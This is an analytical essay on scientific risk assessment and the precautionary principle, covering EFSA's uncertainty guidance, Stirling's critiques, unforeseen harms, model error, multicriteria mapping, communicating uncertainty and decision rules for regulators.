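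Stirling's best reply is that experts and officials do not handle numbers so carefully. The nuclear case supports him, since a regulator told only that the risk of a meltdown was unknown might well have prepared better than one told it was "less than one in a million". An honest range would have been more useful than either statement. If experts had put the risk between one in a million and one in a thousand per reactor-year, a regulator could have calculated that 400 reactors would have an expected 0.004 to 4 accidents in a decade. The upper figure would have been a strong argument for emergency plans, whereas calling the risk unknown was not.

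A probability based on little evidence is better than an admission of ignorance if the expert gives a wide enough range and the official pays attention to its width. Neither condition is safe to assume, and Cooke's results are evidence against the first. A single figure such as "20%", from an expert who could not have ruled out 2% or 60%, is worse than "unknown" because it hides the expert's uncertainty, which is what the official most needs to know about the figure. EFSA's rules allow such an expert to give a range but do not require it. Stirling's objection would be much weaker if EFSA required a range whenever the evidence was thin.

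## The objection that some outcomes have not been thought of

An expert who is unsure how likely an outcome is can give a wide range of probabilities, but only after thinking of the outcome. Around 1930, manufacturers began to sell chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as coolants for refrigerators because the chemicals were neither flammable nor poisonous to people. A careful assessor could have given probabilities for fires, leaks and poisonings, but not for damage to the ozone layer, because nobody warned that CFCs might destroy it until the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did so in 1974. Stirling calls this condition ignorance, and EFSA calls the missing possibilities unknown unknowns.

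Outcomes that nobody has thought of are a more serious problem for subjective probability than outcomes whose likelihood is uncertain, because Bayes' rule, the usual rule for learning from evidence, works only on possibilities that someone has already listed.

### Updating on a surprise

An assessor's probabilities must add up to 1 across all the possible answers. If the assessor doubts that the list is complete, they can add a final entry, "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all. Suppose vets are investigating a new illness in cattle (the figures are invented). They give 60% to an infection, 30% to a poison and 10% to something else. They then discover that only animals over four years old fall ill, a pattern they would expect in 1% of infections and 2% of poisonings. They can't say how often they would expect it from "something else", because they don't know what that is.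 If *c* stands for this missing figure, Bayes's rule gives:

P(infection | pattern) = (0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × *c*) = 0.006 / (0.012 + 0.1*c*)

If *c* is 0, the probability of an infection is 50%. If *c* is 1, it is about 5%, and the probability of "something else" has risen from 10% to 89%. The vets therefore don't know whether, after their discovery, an infection is as likely as not or nearly ruled out.

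The catch-all creates much less uncertainty when a listed explanation predicts the evidence well. If 90% of infections showed the pattern, the probability of an infection would be between 84% and 99% whatever the value of *c*. So the calculation fails when the evidence is improbable under every listed explanation, which is when the vets most need it. They can still compare the listed explanations. Poisoning was half as likely as infection before the discovery and is equally likely after it, but an official can't work out from this how likely either is.

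The British statistician George Barnard raised this difficulty with Savage in a discussion that Savage published in 1962 and a blog reposted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Barnard argued that probabilities add up to 1 only if they cover every possibility, and that "it is just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses". In *The Problem of New Theories*, Aronowitz describes Bayesian learning as eliminating possibilities while preserving the relationships among the rest. When somebody thinks of a new explanation, Bayes's rule does not determine how much probability to give it.

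### Unimagined harms and ignored warnings

The European Environment Agency, which informs EU environmental policy, published two volumes of case histories called *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. They are a natural place to look for harms that nobody had imagined. Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings* lists the first volume's 14 cases, which include CFCs and related chemicals, asbestos, mad cow disease (BSE) and DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to pregnant women.

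The case of CFCs supports the argument from ignorance only up to 1974. After that, governments had a specific warning of uncertain strength, but they did not agree on a treaty to cut production until 1987. Even with that warning, the models of the time did not predict the deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985.

Asbestos gives the argument little support. In 1898 British factory inspectors reported that the dust was harming workers, but an EU-wide ban took effect only in 2005. BSE also gives it little support, at least on the danger to people. In 1989 British advisers considered whether people could catch the disease from cattle and called the risk "remote". In 1996 the government announced that people probably had caught it. The advisers had considered the right outcome but misjudged its probability, or at least described it with a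 word that let others ignore it. DES is a mixed case. Animal experiments in the 1930s had linked hormones of its kind to cancer, but before 1971 doctors had little reason to expect that the daughters of women who took the drug would develop a rare cancer many years after birth.

Sorting the cases this way matters because they need different remedies. More research or a clearly stated probability might have helped with BSE, but neither would have led an assessor in 1930 to consider the ozone layer. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making* draws a similar distinction between insufficient science and science that people misinterpret or ignore.

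The two volumes cannot show how common unimagined harms are. Slides from CHE (2013), a network concerned with health and the environment, list the questions that guided each case study, and the first is when a plausible early warning appeared. Cases with warnings were therefore the most likely to be included.

Unimagined consequences can also count in favour of a new technology. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a reasonable alternative. The decision-makers did not know that burning coal would change the climate, so they missed one of the best reasons for their choice. An official who refuses a new product because it might have unknown harms must consider whether the product it would replace has them too. The older product has usually had more time to reveal its harms,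 which is a reason to trust it more, but coal had been in use for centuries by 1904 and the decision-makers still did not know about its effect on the climate.

### The review of alleged false alarms

Opponents of precaution often argue that officials who act on possible harms will restrict many harmless things. The 2001 volume contained no such cases, although its editors had invited industry to suggest some. Hansen and Tickner tried to supply some in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the 2013 volume.

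They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm or over-regulation. They then checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies, using national reviews and journal articles where necessary. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce the risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

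Four of the 88 cases qualified as unnecessary precaution. In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize for fear of a crop disease that did not return. In 1976 it began to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977 it required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, and for years it was reluctant to allow food to be irradiated to kill germs. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, such as mobile phones, the science was still unsettled. In the rest, no government had acted, critics had considered only one of several possible harms, or the dispute was about the side effects of the remedy.

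Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, that critics of regulation often choose bad examples. Most of the 88 cases came from a few works, several of them by such critics, so the four false alarms among them do not show how often precautionary measures prove unnecessary. The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because it requires evidence of harmlessness, which is rare. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its class of probable non-carcinogens. Without the unsettled cases, there were four false alarms and roughly 30 real risks, so false alarms made up about one in eight of the two groups together.

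John Graham, one of the critics Hansen and Tickner discuss, argued that precaution after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had stopped the building of new American reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner deny that this was a false alarm, because accidents were a real danger and nuclear power also had problems with cost and waste. That is a good answer to the claim that the fears were groundless, but it doesn't address Graham's complaint that relying on fossil fuels was worse.

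All 88 alarms in the review concerned a harm that somebody had named. The review is therefore evidence about how governments respond to warnings, but it offers very little evidence about whether they should restrict products for fear of harms that nobody can describe.

### EFSA's replies and the question of "any adverse effect"

EFSA replies to Stirling that experts need no complete list of alternatives, and this is right for a named harm. The vets can even give a probability for "neither an infection nor a poison", because finding the cause would show whether that is true. Benford and colleagues warn that people tend to underestimate the probability of the other answers when grouping them together, so the vets' 10% for "something else" may be too low.

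However, officials usually want to know whether a product is safe, which seems to mean whether it has any adverse effect at all. This question passes EFSA's test only if there is a conceivable study that would settle it. If investigators could spend a century comparing two worlds, identical except that only one had CFCs, they would still have to decide what to measure. A team from 1930 might have counted fires, poisonings and cancers without looking at the upper atmosphere. Even a team that could measure everything would have to agree on which differences were adverse.

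A panel could respond by listing specific harms and giving the probability that at least one of them will occur. This meets EFSA's test, but it gives only a lower limit for the probability of any harm, listed or not. If the panel's figure is 2%, the probability of harm could be anywhere from 2% to 100%, so an official who reads the figure as "98% safe" has misunderstood it.

Assessors could also ask whether authorities will restrict the product within 30 years because of a kind of harm that the assessment does not mention. This question is well-defined, and past approvals provide evidence. If authorities had restricted 3 of 200 comparable products for such reasons, 1.5% would be a sensible starting point (again, the figures are invented). It would be too low if some harms had gone unnoticed, or if the new product were much stranger than the earlier ones. Still, experts can estimate how often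 they have been surprised without knowing what the next surprise will be, although EFSA does not ask them to.

Benford and colleagues treat every assessment as conditional on there being no unknown unknowns, and expect officials to bear this in mind. They suggest officials might treat a novel issue differently from one that scientists have studied for a long time. This is honest, but a condition attached to every assessment does not help an official distinguish a novel product, such as a new nanomaterial, from a familiar one, such as vinegar. Assessors are better placed than officials to judge how novel a product is and how often similar products have caused surprises. EFSA makes the same argument for having experts quantify the uncertainties they know about.

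### Allowing for a wrong model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to include some of this doubt in the number. When a report calculates the probability of a disaster, they argue, it gives the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X stands for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

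Suppose a model puts the probability of a disaster at one in a million. The experts think there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously wrong, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The result is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the model's figure, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Even if the model's figure had been one in a billion, the result would still be about one in ten thousand.

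A 1% chance of serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also put the rate of dosing errors in hospitals at about 1 to 2%, even though the staff know that lives are at stake.

Two of their historical examples show that a probability of model error can allow for both oversight and ignorance in Stirling's sense. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model. This was an oversight, since they understood the relevant theory. Lord Kelvin's mistake was due to ignorance. In the nineteenth century he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million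 years old, without allowing for the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody then knew about.

An error might also mean that the true risk is lower than the model's figure. Ord and colleagues reply that the true risk can be only slightly lower than one in a billion but could be much higher. They accept that no argument can remove the doubt completely, but independent arguments can reduce it. If two safety arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in ten thousand. Physicists gave several arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not create a black hole that would destroy the Earth, so that if one argument failed another might still hold. But arguments by the same group of specialists can share a mistake, so it would be unwise just to multiply their error rates.

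This method fits EFSA's rules better than it first appears. Ord and colleagues ask whether a model is adequate, meaning accurate enough for its purpose, rather than whether it is correct. EFSA similarly asks how far a model's result might be from the truth.

The hardest figure to justify is the probability of disaster if the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it should be for the collider. In the worked example, lowering it from 1% to 0.01% reduces the total probability of disaster to about one in 500,000, and raising it to 50% increases the total to about one in 200. The vets also lacked a figure of this kind, because they could not say what to expect if none of their explanations was right. The formula does not supply such a figure, but it requires experts to state the one they have assumed. An official should therefore not rely on a tiny probability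 of catastrophe unless the experts can explain why a disaster would be improbable even if their model failed.

Some people worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that when nobody can see how an action could cause a disaster, not doing it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answer is convincing for dropping a pencil but less convincing for releasing a chemical that would spread through the whole atmosphere, because the release would affect many more things than leaving the chemical in the factory.

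### Learning of a new possibility

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a rule, called Reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when somebody thinks of a new possibility. As Steele and Stefánsson explain it, the new possibility takes some probability from the old ones, but the ratios between rival old possibilities stay the same. Suppose the vets had considered only infection and poisoning, with infection twice as likely, until a colleague suggested a misfolded protein. If they give the protein 40%, they should give infection 40% and poisoning 20%. The rule does not determine how much probability the protein should get.

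Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the part about ratios does not hold in general. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio between two old possibilities has changed, and rationally so. The same could happen to the vets if the protein explained evidence that had seemed to point to a poison. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that any general rule of this kind exists.

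People seem to follow the rule in simple cases. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues report in *Revising Beliefs in Light of the Unforeseen* that participants in their experiments did not systematically depart from it when the changed situation kept some elements of the old one. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), reports that participants eventually abandoned their old model if a complete change of regime was possible. An earlier version, *Reverse Bayesianism*, reports that participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when they could not reasonably have foreseen one. If experts are similar, they are unlikely to allow for surprises unless asked.

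Steele and Stefánsson think that people can sometimes anticipate a surprise without knowing what it will be. They may recognise that a situation is new, or more complex than ones where they have previously overlooked something important. The main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it on anything like the necessary scale. Steele and Stefánsson recommend adding an entry for unspecified outcomes to the list of known ones. This entry covers only what the decision-maker suspects is missing, whereas the catch-all is meant to cover every other way the world might be.

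Suppose the known outcomes of a project have an average gain of 10 units, and the decision-maker gives a 5% probability to an unspecified outcome with an average loss of 300. The expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300, or −5.5. The decision-maker can therefore reject the project without a special rule for precaution, even though its known outcomes are positive on average. But the result depends on both estimates. If the loss were 100, the expected value would be 4.5 and the project would go ahead. Some economists whom Steele and Stefánsson cite would base the probability on how often the decision-maker has overlooked something before. That is reasonable for the two-hundredth food additive, but the record gives much less guidance for a technology with no close predecessors, and a supporter and an opponent could each defend the figures that suited them.

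## Contested questions and whether advice should give one answer

Two people can agree on everything a new technology will do and still disagree about whether to allow it. If a genetically modified (GM) crop raises farmers' incomes but leaves fewer weeds for birds to feed on, one may call the result progress and the other damage. Stirling calls this ambiguity. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012), he points out that it can persist even after the outcomes have occurred, so more data may not resolve it.

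EFSA asks for probabilities only on well-defined questions, meaning those that some conceivable study would settle to everyone's satisfaction. Its critics object that somebody must first decide which harms, populations and alternatives to consider. That decision can largely determine the answer before any expert gives a probability.

### What counts as harm from a GM crop

According to Stirling, much of the dispute over GM crops is about what counts as harm, and only partly about how likely it is. Different people worry about human health, ecosystems, local food cultures, small farmers' livelihoods, and companies' control of seeds through patents. Suppose a GM crop has no detectable effect on the people who eat it, reduces the number of weed seeds in the fields, and raises farm profits. Health assessors would find no harm, ecologists would find harm, and economists would find a benefit, without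 contradicting each other.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of harm. *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer* discusses the Farm Scale Evaluations, British field trials that compared weedkiller-tolerant GM crops with conventional varieties. In 2003 the researchers reported that wildlife did worse with GM oilseed rape and beet but better with GM maize. Some scientists objected that the trials measured the effects of a whole way of farming rather than those of the genetic modification itself. They wanted the GM crops compared with weedkiller-tolerant varieties bred by conventional means.

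A panel could compare GM beet with ordinary beet or with conventionally bred tolerant beet. Either comparison would pass EFSA's test, because field trials could settle it. The panel might give a 95% probability that GM beet is worse for wildlife than ordinary beet, and a 10% probability that it is worse than the conventionally bred tolerant beet. Both figures could be well supported, but an official who saw only one might not realise the other existed.

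The choice of experts can have a similar effect. Stirling and Mayer report that molecular biologists tend to be more confident than ecologists that they can predict a GM crop's hazards from its parent plant and the added genes. In *Reductionism in EFSA Risk* (2020), a set of slides from ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of EFSA, Brian Wynne argues that narrow questions and narrow expertise reinforce each other in the agency's work.

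This shows that a probability can be a sound answer to a question that officials or the public did not mean to ask, but not that a probability is the wrong way to answer a well-defined question.

### Post-normal science and conditional advice

In the early 1990s Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two theorists of science and policy, proposed post-normal science. It is meant for problems where, in a phrase that Lofstedt and Bouder quote, "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted practitioners and affected people to help judge whether the science was good enough for the decision. But campaigners and companies can argue that almost any disputed product does or doesn't fit this description.

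Funtowicz and Ravetz also devised NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree), a notation for the quality of numbers. A scientist who reports "20 milligrams, plus or minus 5" has given the numeral, unit and spread. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the figure is. The pedigree rates the method behind it, typically from 0 to 4 on each of several points, such as whether scientists measured the quantity itself or a stand-in. The melamine level that EFSA assumed for milk powder in 2008 would score badly on that point, since it came from infant formula.

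A pedigree score, like Aven's ratings of knowledge, does not measure how large the error might be. It also offers little protection against ambiguity, because a figure with an excellent pedigree can still be the answer to the wrong question.

Stirling's remedy for that problem is "plural and conditional" advice, which he recommended to EFSA at its conference in October 2015. *Looking to the Future of Food Governance* (Stirling, 2015), his slides for the talk, gives the general form as "if A, then x" and "if B, then y". Advisers would report that GM beet harms wildlife if the alternative is ordinary beet, and probably makes little difference if the alternative is conventionally bred tolerant beet. Officials would then decide which comparison matters.

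However, the number of conditional answers grows quickly. Three kinds of harm, three alternatives and two assumptions about how farmers behave already give 18. Somebody has to pick the few that officials will read, and in doing so frames the question again.

### Multicriteria mapping

Stirling developed multicriteria mapping partly to let people with different views make these choices for themselves. The researchers usually interview each participant separately for two to three hours. Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, divide the method into five steps:

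1. The researchers describe several core options for reaching a shared goal, and the participant may add more.
2. The participant chooses the criteria for comparing the options, such as wildlife or farm income, and may rule out an option on principle.
3. The participant scores each option on each criterion twice, once on optimistic and once on pessimistic assumptions, and explains the difference.
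4. The participant gives each criterion a weight to show how important it is.
5. Software puts the scores on a common scale, multiplies them by the weights and adds them up. The participant reviews the resulting ranges and may go back and change any earlier step.

The table shows an invented example with two options and two criteria. Each range runs from the pessimistic to the optimistic score.

| Option | Wildlife | Farm income | Total if wildlife has 70% of the weight | Total if wildlife has 30% of the weight |
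|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 60–90 | 20–50 | 48–78 | 32–62 |
| GM | 30–60 | 60–80 | 39–66 | 51–74 |

Two participants who agreed on every score would still prefer different options if one cared mostly about wildlife and the other mostly about income. Coburn and colleagues want researchers to publish such differences along with the participants' reasons. They warn against using the method merely to produce one combined ranking.

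The first application, in Britain in the late 1990s, compared ways of growing oilseed rape. Stirling carried it out with Mayer, who directed the campaign group GeneWatch UK. The food company Unilever paid for it. EJOLT's *Guide to MCE*, a handbook for environmental campaigners, summarises the results. The 12 participants came from government, universities, industry and campaign groups. They considered six core options: organic farming, farming with reduced pesticide use, conventional intensive farming, and GM crops under three different sets of rules. Between them they used 117 criteria.

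The GM options were clearly the best for only three participants, all linked to government or industry. For two others with such links, the result depended on the assumptions, and organic farming sometimes did better. One participant put all the weight on a single health criterion, gave every GM option the highest score and every other option the lowest, and saw no uncertainty. Participants disagreed mainly about which issues to include and how to measure them, and less about weights or technical uncertainties. This supports the critics' view that framing was the main source of the dispute.

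The researchers chose the 12 participants to cover a spread of opinion, so three out of 12 is not a vote against GM crops, and a different 12 could have given a different count. Stirling had also been a director of Greenpeace International, which campaigns against GM crops. The participants did their own scoring, which limited the influence of the researchers' views on the results, but the researchers chose the participants and the core options.

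The results were more useful to an official than a list of disagreements would have been. Conventional intensive farming did rather poorly from every participant's point of view. For industry and public-interest participants alike, voluntary controls on where farmers could grow GM crops generally came out as mediocre or worst among the GM rules. An official could therefore have doubted both options without first settling whose values were right.

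The method has a serious gap, though, because it does not attach probabilities to the optimistic and pessimistic scores. In the invented example, an official learns that GM farming could score as low as 30 on wildlife but not whether this is likely. Researchers could fill the gap by letting participants choose the harms and alternatives, and then asking experts for the probability of each harm. This would give critics a wider set of questions while still giving EFSA the probabilities it wants.

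Time is another obstacle. University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* describes a study of obesity policy with more than 180 respondents in nine countries. At two to three hours each, the interviews would take at least 360 hours before any analysis. EFSA publishes more than 500 assessments and reports a year, so it could use the method for at most a few very contentious ones.

### Whether officials can do all the framing

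EFSA replies that decision-makers are responsible for framing a question and consulting stakeholders about it. The democratic argument for this arrangement is good, because nobody elects EFSA's experts and a toxicologist has no special authority on whether skylarks matter more than farm incomes.

The history of GM regulation also gives EFSA some support. In 2001 EU lawmakers revised the rules on releasing GM organisms so that assessors had to consider the indirect effects of changed farming practices as well as the effects of the crop itself. Critics had wanted a broader question, politicians adopted one, and scientists then had to produce data to answer it. The Farm Scale Evaluations were the kind of study the new rules would require.

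But Stirling and Mayer argue that value judgements also arise at the most detailed level of an assessment, after officials have approved the main question. Suppose an official asks whether a GM crop will reduce farmland wildlife by more than 20%. The panel still has to decide what to count, and it might judge the probability to be 60% for wild plants but 10% for birds. The official may never have thought about this difference, and EFSA's rules allow the assessors to agree such smaller questions among themselves.

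Officials should therefore decide these questions, but assessors often have to point them out. Officials cannot choose between plants and birds if they do not know that the answer depends on that choice, and often only the assessors will know. Whenever a disputed definition would noticeably change the conclusion, assessors should report both results or ask officials which definition to use. This would be a modest change for EFSA, whose experts already give conditional conclusions when they cannot quantify an uncertainty and could do the same when people disagree about what to count.

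EFSA does discuss with officials how to use its advice. *Degree of certainty in scientific advice* (Sahlin, Hart and Zilliacus, 2022) reports on a workshop with 76 participants, including 28 from the European Commission's health and food safety department and 22 risk managers from member states. The workshop concentrated on contaminants, biological hazards, and plant and animal health. It did not cover GM crops or pesticides, which need authorisation and cause many of the fiercest arguments about framing.

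EFSA has also borrowed from its critics. Sahlin and Troffaes point out in *A note on EFSA's ongoing efforts to increase transparency of uncertainty* that the 2016 draft guidance included NUSAP and recommended qualitative methods to complement numbers. Laura Maxim, who helped write EFSA's later guidance on communication, had earlier published on the quality of policy science with Jeroen van der Sluijs, a critic of number-centred assessment. The two camps still disagree about what should appear in the conclusion. EFSA wants one overall probability or range, while Stirling wants several answers side by side.

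### Fears that openness will backfire

Lofstedt and Bouder have the opposite complaint. They fear that EFSA may publish too much uncertainty and that people on any side of a dispute will exploit it. Opponents of climate policy have cited scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait, while campaigners and the Swedish government have cited it as a reason to ban chemicals that may disrupt hormones. Lofstedt and Bouder also expect supporters of post-normal science to treat each uncertainty that EFSA admits as further proof that conventional risk assessment has failed. Officials might then restrict hazardous substances regardless of how much people are exposed to them.

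They doubt that EFSA needs to take this chance for the sake of public trust. They report that no more than 12% of people trusted their national food regulators after the mad cow disease (BSE) crisis. By 2010, 64% trusted national and European food agencies to give accurate information. These figures come from different questions, so they are only a rough guide to how much trust had recovered.

Lofstedt and Bouder interviewed 51 people who worked for four national governments, the Commission and several EU agencies. They do not report how many interviewees shared these fears, so the interviews are weak evidence that the fears are justified. The drug company Merck paid for part of the research, along with Dutch and Swedish public bodies.

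EFSA's Scientific Committee answered similar comments during its consultation. It replied that officials cannot apply the precautionary principle properly without knowing how uncertain the science is, and that better information on this should reduce misuse. Sahlin and Troffaes accept that greater openness may lead to more calls for precaution, but they deny that this entitles assessors to withhold what they know from officials. They ask what would happen if somebody later accused a risk assessor of hiding uncertainty. They also separate communication between assessors and officials from communication with the public, which may need different wording and prior testing. (Sahlin later worked with EFSA on the workshop report.)

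Sahlin and Troffaes are right about the assessor's duty. An official who bans a product after learning that the probability of harm could be as high as 20% may be using the information well. Precaution would be a mistake if officials or campaigners reacted the same way to "up to 20%" and "less than 0.1%". That mistake is easier to see when assessors give a number than when they write "some uncertainty".

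Their separation of audiences is harder to maintain in practice because EFSA publishes its assessments. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, estimate that only about a tenth come with a news story, video or other material for a wider audience. Most people will never see the rest, but campaigners and companies can search every assessment for sentences they can use.

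### Stated uncertainty and public trust

Experiments can test whether stating uncertainty lowers trust, but EFSA had little evidence available when it wrote its guidance. Hart and colleagues reported in 2019 that the literature on how best to communicate scientific uncertainty was equivocal and contained little data. EFSA had commissioned focus groups in 2016 and run an online survey in several languages in 2017 to ask people how well they understood different statements of uncertainty and which they preferred. Hart and colleagues used the results cautiously because both studies had flaws in their design and execution.

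Earlier research on how people respond to uncertainty is mixed. Lofstedt and Bouder cite 2003 work by Susan Miles and Lynn Frewer on GM food and pesticides, hazards over which people feel they have little control. When the institutions in charge admitted uncertainty about such hazards, people could come to see them as more serious. But Frewer and other colleagues had found in 2002 that people accept scientific uncertainty more readily than a lack of action or interest from the government. In studies of weather forecasts, where people expect uncertainty, they welcomed it.

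The most discouraging results come from US studies by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in the 1990s. Many respondents just wanted to know whether a substance was safe. Some thought an agency that discussed uncertainty was incompetent or dishonest. When scientists disagreed about an environmental health risk, 65% said they would assume the worst case was true, "just in case".

That 65% describes how people expect to react to scientific disagreement, not how much trust an agency loses by stating its uncertainty. To measure that loss, researchers would have to show similar groups the same conclusion with and without the uncertainty and compare their trust in the agency. Lofstedt and Bouder give no such effect sizes. Several of the studies they cite also measured how risky people thought something was, which can rise while trust stays the same. A person who learns that a safety estimate is shaky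 may reasonably worry more about the product and think no worse of the scientists who said so.

If people tolerate uncertainty better when they can see somebody acting on it, as Frewer's results suggest, an agency should announce the uncertainty and the response together. EFSA can't do this by itself, because officials outside EFSA choose the response and, as Hart and colleagues note, usually need more time after the assessment is complete. Separating assessors from decision-makers may therefore make admitted uncertainty more alarming than if one body did both jobs.

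An agency that omits information also runs a risk that a short experiment would miss, because people may find out later. Lofstedt and Bouder themselves think that trust in the British agriculture ministry would probably have fallen less if policy-makers had been open about the uncertain link between BSE and human disease. Like Sahlin and Troffaes, they think agencies should test their messages before publishing them. Hart and colleagues add that researchers should include decision-makers in such tests, to find out whether they reach different conclusions when experts express the same uncertainty in different ways.

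## How probability and precaution lead to decisions

After experts give their advice, an official still has to decide what to do. Many advocates of precaution think officials can sometimes decide without a probability, because the possibility of serious harm is reason enough to act. EU law partly reflects this view by letting officials act before they have a full risk assessment, but lawmakers and judges also expect them to judge the harm plausible.

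### What EU law requires

Article 7 of the European Union's general food law allows provisional measures when an assessment of the available information identifies a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than the chosen level of protection requires, and officials must review them within a reasonable time. Although the article does not mention probability, officials can hardly tell whether a measure is proportionate without some idea of how likely and how severe the harm is.

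Two years earlier, the European Commission (2000) had explained how it meant to apply the principle in *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*. Officials need "reasonable grounds for concern", based on as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Being unable to quantify the probability of harm does not justify inaction, and officials should take account of a minority of scientists whose credibility and reputation others recognise. However, the Commission tells officials not to aim for zero risk, and to compare the most likely consequences of acting and not acting, which requires at least ranking consequences by likelihood. A precautionary measure may be a ban, a research project or a public warning, so weak evidence need not lead to a drastic response.

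The best-known court case on the principle concerned antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. In December 1998 the EU Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of them because it feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make human medicines less effective. Pfizer, the only manufacturer of one of the four, virginiamycin, sued. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes the scientific dispute. Danish scientists had warned that virginiamycin could make bacteria resistant to a group of related medicines, although Danish doctors did not yet use those medicines. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition answered that the Danish data did not justify a ban, and that a full risk assessment was impossible without quantitative evidence of the spread of resistance from livestock.

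In September 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. The judges held that authorities need not prove a risk is real, or wait until people suffer harm, but may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". According to the Court's press release, reprinted by Times Higher Education (2002) as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, risk "entails some probability" of the harm. According to Segnana, authorities may also reject their scientific committee's advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The 1998 ban predated Article 7, so the judges were interpreting the general principle, not the article.

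None of these rules requires a numerical estimate of risk. The Commission also cites a trade dispute over growth hormones, in which the World Trade Organization's appeal body rejected the view that a risk assessment must be quantitative and establish a minimum degree of risk. European officials must therefore judge that a harm is more than hypothetical, but the law does not specify how probable the harm must be or how to weigh it against the benefits.

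### One product under three rules

Suppose a product is worth 10 to society if it is harmless and −200 if it is harmful, in units such as millions of euros or years of healthy life. If officials restrict it, society gets 0 either way.

| Decision | Result if harmless | Result if harmful | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10 | −200 | −200 | 200 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

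One rule is to choose the option with the higher expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the product is harmful, then:

Expected value of allowing = 10 × (1 − *p*) − 200 × *p* = 10 − 210*p*

Restricting the product has an expected value of 0, so the official should allow it only if *p* is below 10/210, or about 4.8%. Allowing it has an expected value of 7.9 if *p* is 1% and −11 if *p* is 10%.

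Under maximin, the official chooses the option with the least bad worst result. The worst result is 0 for restricting the product and −200 for allowing it, so the official restricts it. Under minimax regret, the official looks at how far each result falls short of the best one possible, given whether the product is harmful. This shortfall is the regret, and the official chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Allowing a harmful product gives a regret of 200, while restricting a harmless one gives a regret of only 10, so the official again restricts the product.

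Stirling recommends both rules, but they give the same answer whether the probability of harm is 50% or one in a billion. In this example, an official who follows maximin makes the choice that would have the higher expected value if harm were certain, and one who follows minimax regret makes the choice that would have the higher expected value if harm and safety were equally likely. Either official is therefore acting as if the probability of harm were high, which supports Benford and colleagues' argument that a decision implies a quantitative judgement even if nobody writes one down.

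Maximin can also lead to poor decisions when little is at stake. If the harm were −1 instead of −200, an official following maximin would still restrict the product, giving up a possible gain of 10 to avoid a possible loss of 1. An official following minimax regret would allow it, because that rule also counts forgone gains.

### When the experts give a range

If the experts can say only that the probability of harm is between 1% and 10%, the expected value of allowing the product ranges from +7.9 to −11. The official then needs another rule to decide whether to allow it.

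| How the official treats "1% to 10%" | Expected value of allowing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use the top of the range | −11 | Restrict |
| Use the midpoint, 5.5% | −1.6 | Restrict |
| Use 3.2%, which is about three times 1% and a third of 10% | +3.3 | Allow |
| Restrict only if the whole range is above 4.8% | +7.9 to −11 | Allow |
| Allow only if the whole range is below 4.8% | +7.9 to −11 | Restrict |

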